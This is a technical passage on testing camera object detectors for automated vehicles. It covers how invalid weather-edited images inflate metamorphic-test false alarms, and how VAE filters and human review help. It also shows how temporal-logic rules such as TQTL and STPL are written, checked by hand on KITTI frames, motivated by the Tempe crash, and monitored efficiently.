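Both assessor studies tested image classifiers, so their percentages should not be applied to a detector. Adding fog to a street scene should change fewer labels, because the tester is not searching for a picture that flips the module's answer. In *DeepTest*, Tian and colleagues found few false alarms when they checked by hand, but they call such checking subjective and had already left out large rotations.

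Weather edits can still produce invalid test images. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, studied a company that looks for damage in photographs of power-line equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its software would work in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths to 847 photographs. Two trained labellers rejected edits that distorted the equipment or invented objects. Experts then checked that cracked insulators were still cracked and intact ones still intact. Of the 6,493 image pairs on which the labellers agreed, only 54.2% were valid.

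The experts' check is close to what a detector needs because it concerns one object rather than the whole image. A foggy street image can be a valid test for a car 10 m away and useless for a pedestrian 60 m away. If the fog hides the pedestrian completely, the correct list of objects for the follow-up image no longer includes the pedestrian, and a detector that reports only the car is right. For a detector, "label preservation" therefore covers whether each object is still visible, what class it has and where its box belongs, which a person does not check by approving the image as a whole.

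The tester can also narrow the relation to exclude a doubtful object, as Wang and Su do in MetaOD by leaving the pasted object out of the comparison.

### How many alarms are real

Even a small share of invalid follow-up images can produce most of the alarms. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 follow-up images and 8% are invalid, because a person can't recognise the objects or because the right answer has changed. Suppose also that half of these 800 images raise an alarm, and that 2% of the 9,200 valid images reveal a fault. The tester gets 400 false alarms and 184 real ones, so only about 32% of the alarms are real.

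With i as the share of invalid follow-ups, a as the share of those that raise an alarm, and f as the share of valid follow-ups that reveal a fault, the share of real alarms is

(1 − i) × f / [(1 − i) × f + i × a].

The table keeps *a* at one half and varies the other two. The last row uses the share of invalid pairs in the power-line photographs.

| Invalid follow-ups | Valid follow-ups that reveal a fault | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
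|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 920 | 400 | 70% |
| 8% | 2% | 184 | 400 | 32% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 46 | 400 | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 198 | 50 | 80% |
| 45.8% | 2% | 108 | 2,290 | 5% |

As a detector improves, a larger share of its alarms are false. Cutting the fault rate from 2% to 0.5% removes three quarters of the real faults but reduces total alarms by only 24%, from 584 to 446. A perfect detector would still cause 400 alarms, all of them false. A tester who compares two detectors by their raw violation counts will therefore underestimate the difference between them.

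The 400 invalid images that raise no alarm are also a problem, because they count as passes but provide no evidence of how the detector handles images that might occur in real use.

### Limiting changes to what people still recognise

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to avoid making invalid images. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, proposes that a module should withstand any change that would not alter a person's perception. Their requirement specifies a transformation, the range of its settings, and what should happen to each output. For example, if a transformation moves an object in the image, the object's box should move by the same amount, its class and box size should stay the same, and the detector should neither lose nor gain objects.

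One experiment added noise to a single street photograph and ran the detector YOLOv4 on it. According to a formula that predicts whether people can see a distortion, the noise would be invisible up to a variance of 0.067. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLOv4 report a sign as a traffic light. It also made YOLOv4 detect a car it had missed in the original, so this violation of the metamorphic relation exposed an error in the output for the original photograph.

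The limit looks too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, or about 66 of 255 brightness levels, which most people would notice at once. The experiment used far weaker noise, so its result is still valid, but a tester should look at some images with noise at the limit before relying on a formula to set it.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) measured how much an image can change before people stop recognizing the object in it, using about 2,000 participants. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment covered eight transformations, with 1,000 image pairs for each and five people per image. To compare transformations on one scale, the researchers used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives.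 Visual change is 1 − VIF, or zero if the transformation is invisible or improves the picture.

The team then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the points where people did significantly worse. This gave two limits for each transformation, one for accuracy and one for agreement between people's answers for the original and changed images. For changes in contrast, the accuracy limit was a visual change of 0.77 and the agreement limit was 0.28. A metamorphic test without labels compares two outputs, so it should use the agreement limit.

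None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were under one percentage point on the larger photographs, but the accuracy shortfall reached eight points on the tiny CIFAR-10 images. One requirement is that a classifier keep its answer as often for all changes within the limit as it does for barely visible ones. Comparing these rates is more lenient than failing the module on every violated pair, which is sensible because a limit averaged over many images will still let through some that nobody can recognise.

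The limits do not transfer to other images. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on the larger photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues left object detection for later work. A tester who tries it should measure the change around each object, because a single value for the whole picture barely reflects a change to a distant pedestrian. VIF suits noise, blur, brightness and contrast, but not pasted objects. For point clouds, SORBET's limits, taken from scanner manuals, serve a similar purpose.

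### Filtering out unfamiliar images

A filter can reject bad follow-up images after the generator has made them. DAIV and SelfOracle both train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the data that trained the module. The VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

SelfOracle and DAIV set the threshold for rejecting images differently. SelfOracle, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced to warn of driving errors, fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on normal images. The tester picks the share of normal images that the filter may wrongly reject, such as 1%, and uses the curve to find the matching threshold. DAIV needs a second dataset of images that clearly don't belong to the task, and uses the threshold that best separates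 the two sets.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* and used it to estimate that 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. That estimate is probably too high. For two of the three generators, Riccio and Tonella later found that DAIV accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits and 37% of DLFuzz's, while people accepted 81% and 100%.

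On DeepXplore's digits, the filters' verdicts were mostly the opposite of people's. People recognised 75 of the images and rejected 18. Both filters accepted all 18 rejected images, but DAIV accepted only 10 of the 75 recognised ones and SelfOracle only 15. The original digits have a pure black background, so slight noise there makes an image unfamiliar. Some of the images people rejected were almost entirely black or white, which a VAE can presumably reconstruct easily. On the ordinary photographs, both filters accepted every image, including those that people had rejected.

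Testers also often need unfamiliar images. If a detector's training data contain no snow, a VAE trained on the same data will tend to reject snowy streets, even though cars do drive in snow. For a robustness test, it makes more sense to train the filter on real recordings from the conditions being tested. Neither filter checks labels, so a realistic image of a digit that doesn't match its label still gets through.

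Ghobari and colleagues instead compare each changed image with its original. Their tool, HiL-TV, computes 13 similarity measures, including VIF and the VAE's error, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the pair is valid. When the classifier is unsure, a person decides, and the classifier learns from the answer. On the power-line photographs, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with people judging 19.5% of the pairs. The human answers count as correct, so the classifier was right on about 95% of the pairs it decided itself. On a set of CIFAR-10 images, 96% accuracy required people to judge 48.8% of the pairs. On the power-line photographs, the VAE's error alone had almost no correlation with validity (0.02), while VIF had a correlation of 0.70.

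In the example with 10,000 images, suppose a filter removes 80% of the invalid follow-ups and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. That leaves 80 false alarms and about 166 real ones, which raises the share of real alarms from 32% to 67%. The filter also discards about 18 of the 184 faults, so a tester should look at some of the rejected images too.

### Reviewing a sample of the alarms

Some alarms still need a person to check them. People can check all 584 in about six hours, assuming each takes the 38 seconds of paid time that eleven votes on one box took in the KITTI pedestrian project. This is less work than having people judge 19.5% of the 10,000 follow-ups in advance. Checking MetaOD's 38,345 errors at the same rate would take about 400 hours, so the tester has to sample them.

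Suppose the tester draws 100 of the 584 alarms at random and finds that 32 are real. The 95% interval for the share of real alarms runs from about 24% to 42%, or between 140 and 240 real alarms in total. This estimate is enough to correct a violation rate, but the sample won't reveal every fault. The tester should also sample the alarms from each transformation separately, because heavy fog may cause most of the false alarms and slight blur almost none.

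The reviewer should see the follow-up image before the original. Someone who knows where the pedestrian stood will tend to see a shape there in the foggy version. The detector's boxes should also stay hidden, because the crowdworkers who relabelled KITTI and COCO often accepted a suggested class.

Raters should be able to answer "unsure". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) counts such answers as a separate ambiguity score and also has people rate realism. It argues that a cartoon-like picture may be recognisable and still not be a fair test, whereas the cartoon would be acceptable under Riccio and Tonella's definition. The stricter view seems right for a detector that will only receive camera images. A tester who adopts it should report "unrealistic" and "unrecognisable" separately, so that readers can recount the alarms under either definition.

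### Using relations as filters

A second metamorphic relation can sometimes show whether a violation of the first is a real failure. In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) tested Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator using fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or unusual inputs until something goes wrong. The scenes changed so often that obstacles suddenly appeared and disappeared, which doesn't happen on real streets, so many of the resulting failures meant little. Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They report a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the failures.

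That rate is for a whole driving system in deliberately impossible scenes, so it does not predict how many alarms from a detector will be real. The idea does carry over. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in the clear image and misses the same pedestrian in fog. The tester can't tell from this pair whether the fog was too thick, but can run the detector again at several fog strengths:

- If the detector loses the pedestrian at some strength and never finds them again in thicker fog, the alarm remains open. Either the fog hides the pedestrian from everyone, or the detector gives up too early, and a person has to look.
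- If the detector misses the pedestrian in light fog but finds them in thicker fog, it has made a mistake. The thicker fog left enough to see, so the lighter fog did too.

The check needs no labels and no judgement about what people can recognise. The tester must add the same fog each time and change only its strength. The tester should also ignore cases where the confidence wavers around the cut-off, for example by requiring a clear gap between the two scores.

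## Writing temporal-logic rules for detector output

A metamorphic test needs a changed input, and the tester has to judge whether that input is fair. A rule about how the output may change over time avoids this problem because a tester can check it on the module's output for an ordinary, unlabelled recording.

### The Tempe crash and the rule it suggests

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software classified her.

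| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
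| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as stationary. When it predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a change of class.

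In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use this crash to derive the requirement that a new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The Tempe data violate this rule 5.2 seconds before impact, when the class changes from "vehicle" to "other". If "other" is treated as "no class yet", the first violation comes 3.8 seconds before impact, when the class begins to alternate and the car is more than 70 m away. The rule can be checked without reference labels, so it cannot show whether a class is correct, and software that had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle until impact would have passed.

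### Always, eventually, next and until

A temporal-logic formula is true or false in a particular frame of a sequence. Let p stand for "this object is a cyclist", and suppose that over six frames p is true, true, false, true, false, true.

| Operator | Symbol | True in a frame if | Value in the first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | □p | p is true in this frame and every later one | False |
| Eventually | ◇p | p is true in this frame or some later one | True |
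| Next | ○p | p is true in the next frame | True |
| Until | p U q | q is true in this frame or a later one, and p is true in every frame before that | True if q becomes true in the third frame, false if only in the fourth |

"Until" and "next" are the basic operators. "Eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. "Previous" and "since" are the counterparts of "next" and "until" for earlier frames.

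Some temporal operators behave unexpectedly on recordings because recordings are finite. The last frame has no successor, so ○p is false there for any p, and □○p is false for every recording. Testers therefore often use a weak version, written ○w here, which is true in the last frame. "Eventually always p" holds on a finite recording whenever p is true in the last frame, so such a rule needs a time limit to be of much use.

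### What TQTL, STQL and STPL add

Older temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, so they don't suit a detector's output, in which the number of objects changes from frame to frame.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, adds variables that stand for objects. The formula ∀a. (…) requires something of every object in the frame, and ∃a. (…) requires it of at least one. C(a) is the object's class and P(a) its confidence. TQTL can also freeze a frame, which means storing it for later comparison. After ∀a@x, the variable x holds the current frame, τ − x is the number of seconds since then, and F − x the number of frames. (This is STPL's notation; TQTL's differs slightly.)

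For example, the requirement that some car in the current frame must reach a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds becomes

∃a@x. (C(a) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ ∃b. (b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.9))).

The formula needs the second variable because a, once frozen, keeps the class, confidence and box it had in frame x. The variable b gives the confidence of the object with the same identifier in a later frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues print this example with only one variable. Under their definitions, that version tests the starting frame's confidence every time, so the 1.5 seconds have no effect.

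*Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, an Arizona State University patent document on TQTL, also defines a numeric score for how well detector output satisfies a formula. The output satisfies the formula if the score is above zero. For a rule that requires a confidence above 0.6, a natural score is the confidence minus 0.6, so 0.57 scores −0.03 and 0.20 scores −0.40. A tester can use the scores to sort violations by size.

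TQTL can measure the distance between two box centres but cannot treat the boxes as areas. Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), used in the monitoring tool *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), treats the box of object a as a set of points, written σ(a) here. Its formulas can take intersections (⊓) and unions of such sets, measure their area, or test whether they are empty. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, adds operators that combine regions across frames and also works with 3D volumes.

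| Logic | What it adds | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| TQTL | Objects, their classes and confidences, frozen frames | A cyclist stays a cyclist for five frames |
| STQL | Boxes as regions, with intersection, union and area | A box covers part of the same object's previous box |
| STPL | Regions combined over time, in 2D or 3D | An object's boxes in four successive frames all share some point |

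All three logics work on the object list. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) points out that most perception logics depend on the labels, confidences and track identifiers that the module outputs. If the module never reports a pedestrian, no formula about objects can mention that pedestrian. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead uses a pretrained network to turn each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The logic's basic statements test whether this embedding lies within a set distance of the embeddings of chosen target images, so a rule can describe scenes for which the detector has no class. However, a distance between embeddings has no plain meaning, so a limit on it is harder to debate than a limit of 0.7 overlap or one second.

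### Building the class rule

The class rule is easiest to write from the inside out.

1. b = a → C(b) = C(a). If b has the same identifier as a, it has the same class.
2. ∀b. (b = a → C(b) = C(a)). This holds for every object b in the frame. Objects with other identifiers satisfy it automatically, because an "if" statement is true when its condition is false.
3. □ ∀b. (…). It holds in this frame and all later ones.
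4. ∀a@x. □ ∀b. (…). It holds for every object a in the starting frame, whose class the formula stores.
5. □ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. (…). Every frame serves as a starting frame, so the rule also covers objects that appear later.

The one-second allowance needs a second part. With C(a) = 0 for an object that has no class yet, the complete rule is

□ ∀a@x. [ (C(a) > 0 → □ ∀b. (b = a → C(b) = C(a)))
∧ (C(a) = 0 → ◇(τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ □ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) > 0))) ].

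Both parts of the published formula also include the condition F − x ≥ 1, which skips the starting frame and doesn't change the verdict.

The second part is stricter than the sentence it came from, because ∃b requires the object, once it has its class, to be in every later frame until the recording ends. If a car has no class for half a second, then gets one, and drives out of the picture ten seconds later, it satisfies the sentence but the formula is false. Replacing "∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) > 0)" with "∀b. (b = a → C(b) > 0)" fixes this by requiring the object to have a class only in frames where it is present. An unclassified object that vanishes within a second now passes too, which seems fair because it still had time left to get a class.

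### Checking six KITTI frames by hand

Hekmatnejad and colleagues try their rules on six consecutive KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart, with detections from the SqueezeDet network. The table lists each object's class, confidence, and left and right box edges in pixels.

| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car 0.88, 58–220 | Cyclist 0.75, 479–690 | Pedestrian 0.63, 522–632 | Pedestrian 0.64, 861–954 | |
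| 1 | Car 0.88, 61–217 | Cyclist 0.57, 493–699 | Pedestrian 0.64, 877–972 | | |
| 2 | Car 0.89, 58–220 | Pedestrian 0.65, 511–724 | Pedestrian 0.64, 911–1001 | | |
| 3 | Car 0.92, 56–216 | Cyclist 0.59, 493–705 | Pedestrian 0.72, 541–649 | Car 0.58, 926–1004 | Pedestrian 0.76, 938–998 |
| 4 | Car 0.91, 53–217 | Pedestrian 0.80, 551–658 | | | |
| 5 | Car 0.92, 52–216 | Cyclist 0.62, 506–695 | Pedestrian 0.68, 552–669 | | |

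Every object has a class, so only the first part of the rule matters. Object 1 is always a car and passes. Object 2 starts as a cyclist but is a pedestrian in frame 2. This one mismatch is enough for the recording to break the rule, but a tester looking for faults should keep checking. Comparing each object with itself in every later frame takes 41 comparisons, and nine fail, eight for object 2 and one for object 4.

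The boxes show why object 2 keeps changing class. The IoU in the third column compares its own two boxes.

| Frames | Class of object 2 | IoU | Better match under another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Cyclist to pedestrian | 0.76 | None |
| 2 to 3 | Pedestrian to cyclist | 0.79 | None |
| 3 to 4 | Cyclist to pedestrian | 0.43 | Object 3 in frame 3 (0.82) |
| 4 to 5 | Pedestrian to cyclist | 0.49 | Object 3 in frame 5 (0.84) |

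In frame 2 the box stays where it was and only the class changes, which is a classifier error. In frame 4 the box is half as wide as before and fits the box that carried number 3 a moment earlier, so the identifiers have been swapped. The detector also lost the wide cyclist box in frame 4, which is a different mistake from the one the alarm suggests.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. The numbers run from left to right in all six frames, which would explain the swaps, because the next box became number 2 when the cyclist box disappeared. A real tracker can also swap identifiers when two boxes overlap. The formula's verdict is the same for both kinds of alarm, but one calls for better training data for the classifier and the other for a better tracker.

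The detector labels object 4 as a pedestrian in frame 0 and a car in frame 3. The car box in frame 3 overlaps the pedestrian box of object 5 with an IoU of 0.65, so the detector has probably reported one person twice, under two classes.

The rule also misses a fault. Object 3 jumps about 350 pixels to the right between frames 0 and 1, onto another person, and jumps back in frame 3. Both people are pedestrians, so the class never changes and object 3 satisfies the rule.

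### Loosening a rule that is too strict

Few detectors would pass a rule that allows no class change at all. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in at least four of five frames. STPL has no operator for counting, but a formula can express "at most one wrong frame" as "after a wrong frame, no other frame in the window is wrong". For the class cyclist and a window that starts in frame x, this gives

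□((F − x ≤ 4 ∧ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) ≠ cyclist)) → ○w □(F − x ≤ 4 → ∀b. (b = a → C(b) = cyclist))).

Without labels, nobody knows the right class, so the full rule uses "or" to join one such formula for each class. The window then passes if any single class accounts for all but one of its frames.

Object 2 fails even this rule, because it is classified as a cyclist in only three of frames 0 to 4 and three of frames 1 to 5. With the identifiers corrected, it has no box in frame 4, and four of its five remaining boxes are classified as cyclists. Whether it now passes depends on how the rule treats the missing box. The formula above ignores frames without the object, so frames 0 to 4 contain one wrong class and pass. If a missing box counted as an error, those five frames would contain two errors and fail.

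Another way to loosen a rule is to accept a particular confusion between classes. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of the research project behind STPL, gives a TQTL rule for cyclists. If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still classify the object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. The looser version in Arizona State University's patent document also accepts a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box centre is less than 40 pixels from where the cyclist was.

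On the six frames, object 2 triggers this rule in frame 0 with its confidence of 0.75.

| Frame | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails (cyclist, but only 0.57) | Fails (nearest pedestrian 340 pixels away) |
| 2 | Fails (pedestrian) | Passes (pedestrian 0.65, 37 pixels away) |
| 3 | Fails (cyclist, but only 0.59) | Passes (pedestrian 0.72, 18 pixels away) |
| 4 | Fails (pedestrian) | Passes (pedestrian 0.80, 23 pixels away) |
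| 5 | Passes (cyclist 0.62) | Passes |

The looser rule removes three of the four alarms, and the remaining one reflects a real dip in confidence. It also handles the swapped identifiers, because it accepts any pedestrian near the right place, regardless of identifier. The same tolerance hides faults at long range, where 40 pixels can span several people and the rule can accept a bystander in place of a cyclist the detector has lost.

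The third option is to test fewer starting points. Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a rule that an object's confidence must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops. In their example, an object has confidences of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.64. It passes when the check starts from the first frame, since 0.64 is above 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, but fails when it starts from the second, since 0.64 is below 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. One unusually high confidence therefore makes an ordinary one look like a fault. Their looser version starts the check only when an object is new, meaning that no object in the previous frame had the same identifier.

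In the six frames, object 2 breaks the strict version twice, when it falls from 0.75 to 0.57 after frame 0 and from 0.80 to 0.62 after frame 4. The looser version flags the first drop but not the second, which came from the swapped identifiers. The same restriction doesn't change which recordings fail the class rule, however. If every later class equals the first one, all the classes are equal, so any recording that fails the full rule also fails when only new objects count. The restriction only shortens the list of failed comparisons from nine to three.

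### Rules that pass because nothing triggers them

Another rule from Hekmatnejad and colleagues applies to any pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8. For the next second, the pedestrian's confidence must stay above 0.7, and its box must not overlap any other box. The rule is vacuously true for the six frames because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8.

The highest confidence for a pedestrian is exactly 0.80, for object 2 in frame 4, so a rule that covers pedestrians with confidence "above 0.8" passes because it never applies. If the tester writes "at least 0.8" instead, the rule applies to object 2 and fails in frame 5, where object 2 is a cyclist with a confidence of 0.62 whose box overlaps object 3. The rule also fails if the tester follows the person instead of the object number, because the same person is object 3 in frame 5, with a confidence of 0.68 and a box inside the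 cyclist's.

Vacuous passes are common because most rules have the form "if this happens, that must follow". SqueezeDet gave every object in these frames a class, so the part of the class rule about unclassified objects passes without being tested.

A tester can guard against this by pairing each rule with a formula that says its condition occurred at least once, such as

◇ ∃a. (C(a) = pedestrian ∧ P(a) > 0.8).

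If the companion formula is false, the rule's result should be reported as "not tested" instead of "passed". Counting the triggers is better, because a rule that passed after 4,000 triggers has been tested much more than one that passed after two. A tester can search for recordings that trigger a rule. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) describes a language for this, which resembles text-search patterns but matches sequences of frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues expect such a search to find the parts of a long recording on which the slower STPL rules are worth running.

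### A box must overlap its earlier self

At 25 frames a second, an object cannot move far between frames, so its successive boxes should overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues turn this into a check that the camera's frame rate is high enough. For every new car, the box in each of the next three frames must lie at least 10% within the car's first box. With new(a) short for the condition that the previous frame had no object with this identifier, the formula is

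□ ∀a@x. (new(a) → □(1 ≤ F − x ≤ 3 → ∀b. (b = a → Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(b))))).

Object 1, the car on the left, passes, with 100%, 94% and 89% of its box inside the first one. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six frames satisfy the rule, which is true if the rule applies only to cars. But the printed formula, like the one above, isn't restricted to cars. Applied to every object, it fails because none of object 3's box in frame 1 lies within its box in frame 0. It therefore detects the jump that the class rule missed.

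Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Hekmatnejad and colleagues concede that STPL formulas are complex even for experts, and members of the group built PyFoReL, a Python-like language in which testers can assemble a formula from smaller parts. PyFoReL ensures that the result is valid STPL, but a formula can be valid even if the tester forgot to mention cars. The tester therefore still has to try each rule on a few frames with a known answer.

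Balakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter limit, under which at least 30% of an object's current box must overlap its box in the previous frame. Neither limit catches the swap in frame 4, because the pedestrian box there lies entirely inside the wide cyclist box of frame 3 and the overlap is 100% of the smaller box. IoU would reflect the change of size, but a threshold on IoU fails here because the swap and a correct match have nearly the same value. The swapped box has an IoU of 0.43 with its predecessor, and the person on the right, whom the detector follows correctly from frame 1 to frame 2, has 0.44.

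The two cases differ because no other box fits the person on the right better, while the swapped box has an IoU of 0.82 with object 3. A rule can require that no box with a different number in the previous frame has a higher IoU with the object's current box than the object's own previous box does. This needs a function that returns the IoU, which a tester can add to the STPL software. The tester should run the comparison in both directions, because the swap back in frame 5 appears only when the rule searches frame 5 for the best match to each box in frame 4.

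Overlap can also replace identifiers altogether. In Tempe, the NTSB found that the software treated the object as new after the first change of class. If a module also gives such an object a new number, the class rule has nothing to compare and passes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show how to avoid this by looking for objects whose boxes intersect. A class rule of that kind is

□ ∀a@x. ○w ∃b. (C(b) = C(a) ∧ σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) ≠ ∅),

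which requires every object to overlap some object of the same class in the next frame. On the six frames it raises five alarms:

- After frame 0, the narrow pedestrian box inside the cyclist's disappears.
- After frame 1, the cyclist becomes a pedestrian.
- After frame 3, the cyclist disappears.
- Also after frame 3, the car and the pedestrian on the right both disappear.

None of the five alarms comes from the numbering. In a crowd, however, a lost pedestrian will often overlap a neighbour of the same class, so the rule will pass. Most of the alarms also concern objects that disappeared, which may happen for legitimate reasons.

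### An object may vanish only behind something

Objects leave the picture at its edges, or something nearer hides them. Any other disappearance suggests that the detector lost the object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule says that if a high-confidence object far from the borders is missing from the next frame, another object must have hidden it:

□ ∀a@x. ((P(a) > p ∧ far(a) ∧ ○ ∀b. (b ≠ a)) → hidden(a)).

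Here p is the confidence limit, far(a) compares the edges of the box with four margins, and ∀b. (b ≠ a) means that no object in the next frame has a's identifier. hidden(a) is true if another object's box intersects a's box in the current frame, or if either object's box in the current frame intersects the other's in the next. The formula stores a's last box, so it can still use it after the object has gone. A simpler version accepts any object whose centre is within a set distance, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues call less realistic. The rule exposed inconsistent occlusion labels when it was run on KITTI's tracking labels, as the next section describes.

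The six frames satisfy the rule, but again nothing triggers it, because Hekmatnejad and colleagues count every object as close to a border. With narrower margins and a confidence limit of 0.7, the rule would apply to object 5, the pedestrian on the right, which has a confidence of 0.76 in frame 3 and is gone in frame 4. The rule would accept this disappearance because object 4 overlaps object 5 in frame 3. But object 4, which is labelled a car, is probably a duplicate detection of the same person, and it disappears at the same time. If the rule also required the overlapping object to be present in the next frame, it would flag the disappearance.

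Overlapping boxes also don't show which object is in front. A pedestrian walking in front of a parked car overlaps it the whole way, so the detector could lose the pedestrian at any moment without breaking the rule. On a flat road, the nearer of two objects usually extends lower in the image, so the tester can require the box of the object in front to have the lower bottom edge. LiDAR measures distance directly, so it also works on hills.

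Balakrishnan and colleagues check for the opposite event, an object that appears suddenly. Any object with a confidence above 0.8 and away from the margins must have been detected in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. This catches a detector that loses an object for one frame and finds it again. It also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector is immediately confident. This rule therefore also needs the exception for hidden objects, using the van's box in the previous frame to explain why the pedestrian was not detected.

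## Running specifications on recordings and on live systems

Checking the class rule by hand took 41 comparisons for six frames. A ten-minute drive at ten frames a second has 6,000 frames, so testers use a monitor, a program that checks a formal specification against a recorded or live stream of outputs.

### From the last frame to the first

The monitor that Hekmatnejad and colleagues built for STPL starts at the end of the recording and works backwards. The value of a temporal formula in any frame depends only on that frame and on the formula's value in the next one:

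- "Always p" is true if p is true now and "always p" is true in the next frame.
- "p until q" is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p until q" is true in the next frame.

The last frame has no successor, so "always p" equals p there and "p until q" equals q. In the earlier example, p ("this object is a cyclist") was true, true, false, true, false, true. "Always p" is true in the last frame, false in the one before it, and therefore false in every earlier frame. The monitor needs only one backward pass and stores only the values for the current frame and the next.

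A rule with a frozen frame takes longer to check. The class rule compares later frames with the class an object had in the starting frame, so the monitor repeats the backward pass for every starting frame. Six frames take 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 steps, and 6,000 frames take about 18 million. In each step, the monitor tries every way of assigning objects to the formula's variables. Five objects and three variables give 5³ = 125 combinations.

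### What the full logic costs

For the rules that this monitor handles efficiently, the worst-case running time is proportional to

N^k × v × m × T²,

where N is the largest number of objects in a frame, k the number of object variables, v the number of time variables, m the length of the formula and T the number of frames. Rules about regions add factors for the image resolution and the length of the rule's time window.

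Other STPL formulas can take far more computation to monitor. STPL takes its time variables from an older logic, Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, and monitoring that logic is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. The difficulty comes from formulas that refer to several frozen frames at once, because a naive monitor would try every combination of frames. Five frozen frames in a 200-frame recording allow 200^5 = 3.2 × 10^11 combinations.

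Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore concentrate on a fragment that, roughly, never needs two frozen frames at once. One of their own rules says that an object that leaves the picture on the right may reappear only on the right during the next second. This rule falls outside the fragment because its formula freezes a second frame while still using the first. Within the fragment, the running time is polynomial in the length of the recording but grows exponentially with the number of nested object variables.

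Nested "always" operators on boxes take time proportional to T, because the intersection of any number of rectangles is a single rectangle. "Eventually" operators take unions, which can break into more and more pieces, so three nested "eventually" operators can take time proportional to T⁴.

The table gives running times in seconds on a laptop for recordings from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset with up to 24 objects per frame.

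| Rule | Object variables | 50 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| At some point an object shifts to the right | 2 | 0.519 | 2.76 | 11.31 |
| No object's box ever changes (compared with a frozen box) | 2 | 4.13 | 16.32 | 63.52 |
| No object's box ever changes (union of its boxes equals their intersection) | 1 | 0.029 | 0.119 | 0.176 |
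| Occlusion rule, using box overlap | 3 | 4.97 | 16.07 | 46.88 |
| Occlusion rule, using centre distance | 3 | 2.73 | 10.41 | 33.69 |

The third and fourth rows express the same requirement, but the third takes about 360 times as long on 200 frames. A tester with a slow rule should try rewriting it without the frozen frame before buying a faster computer.

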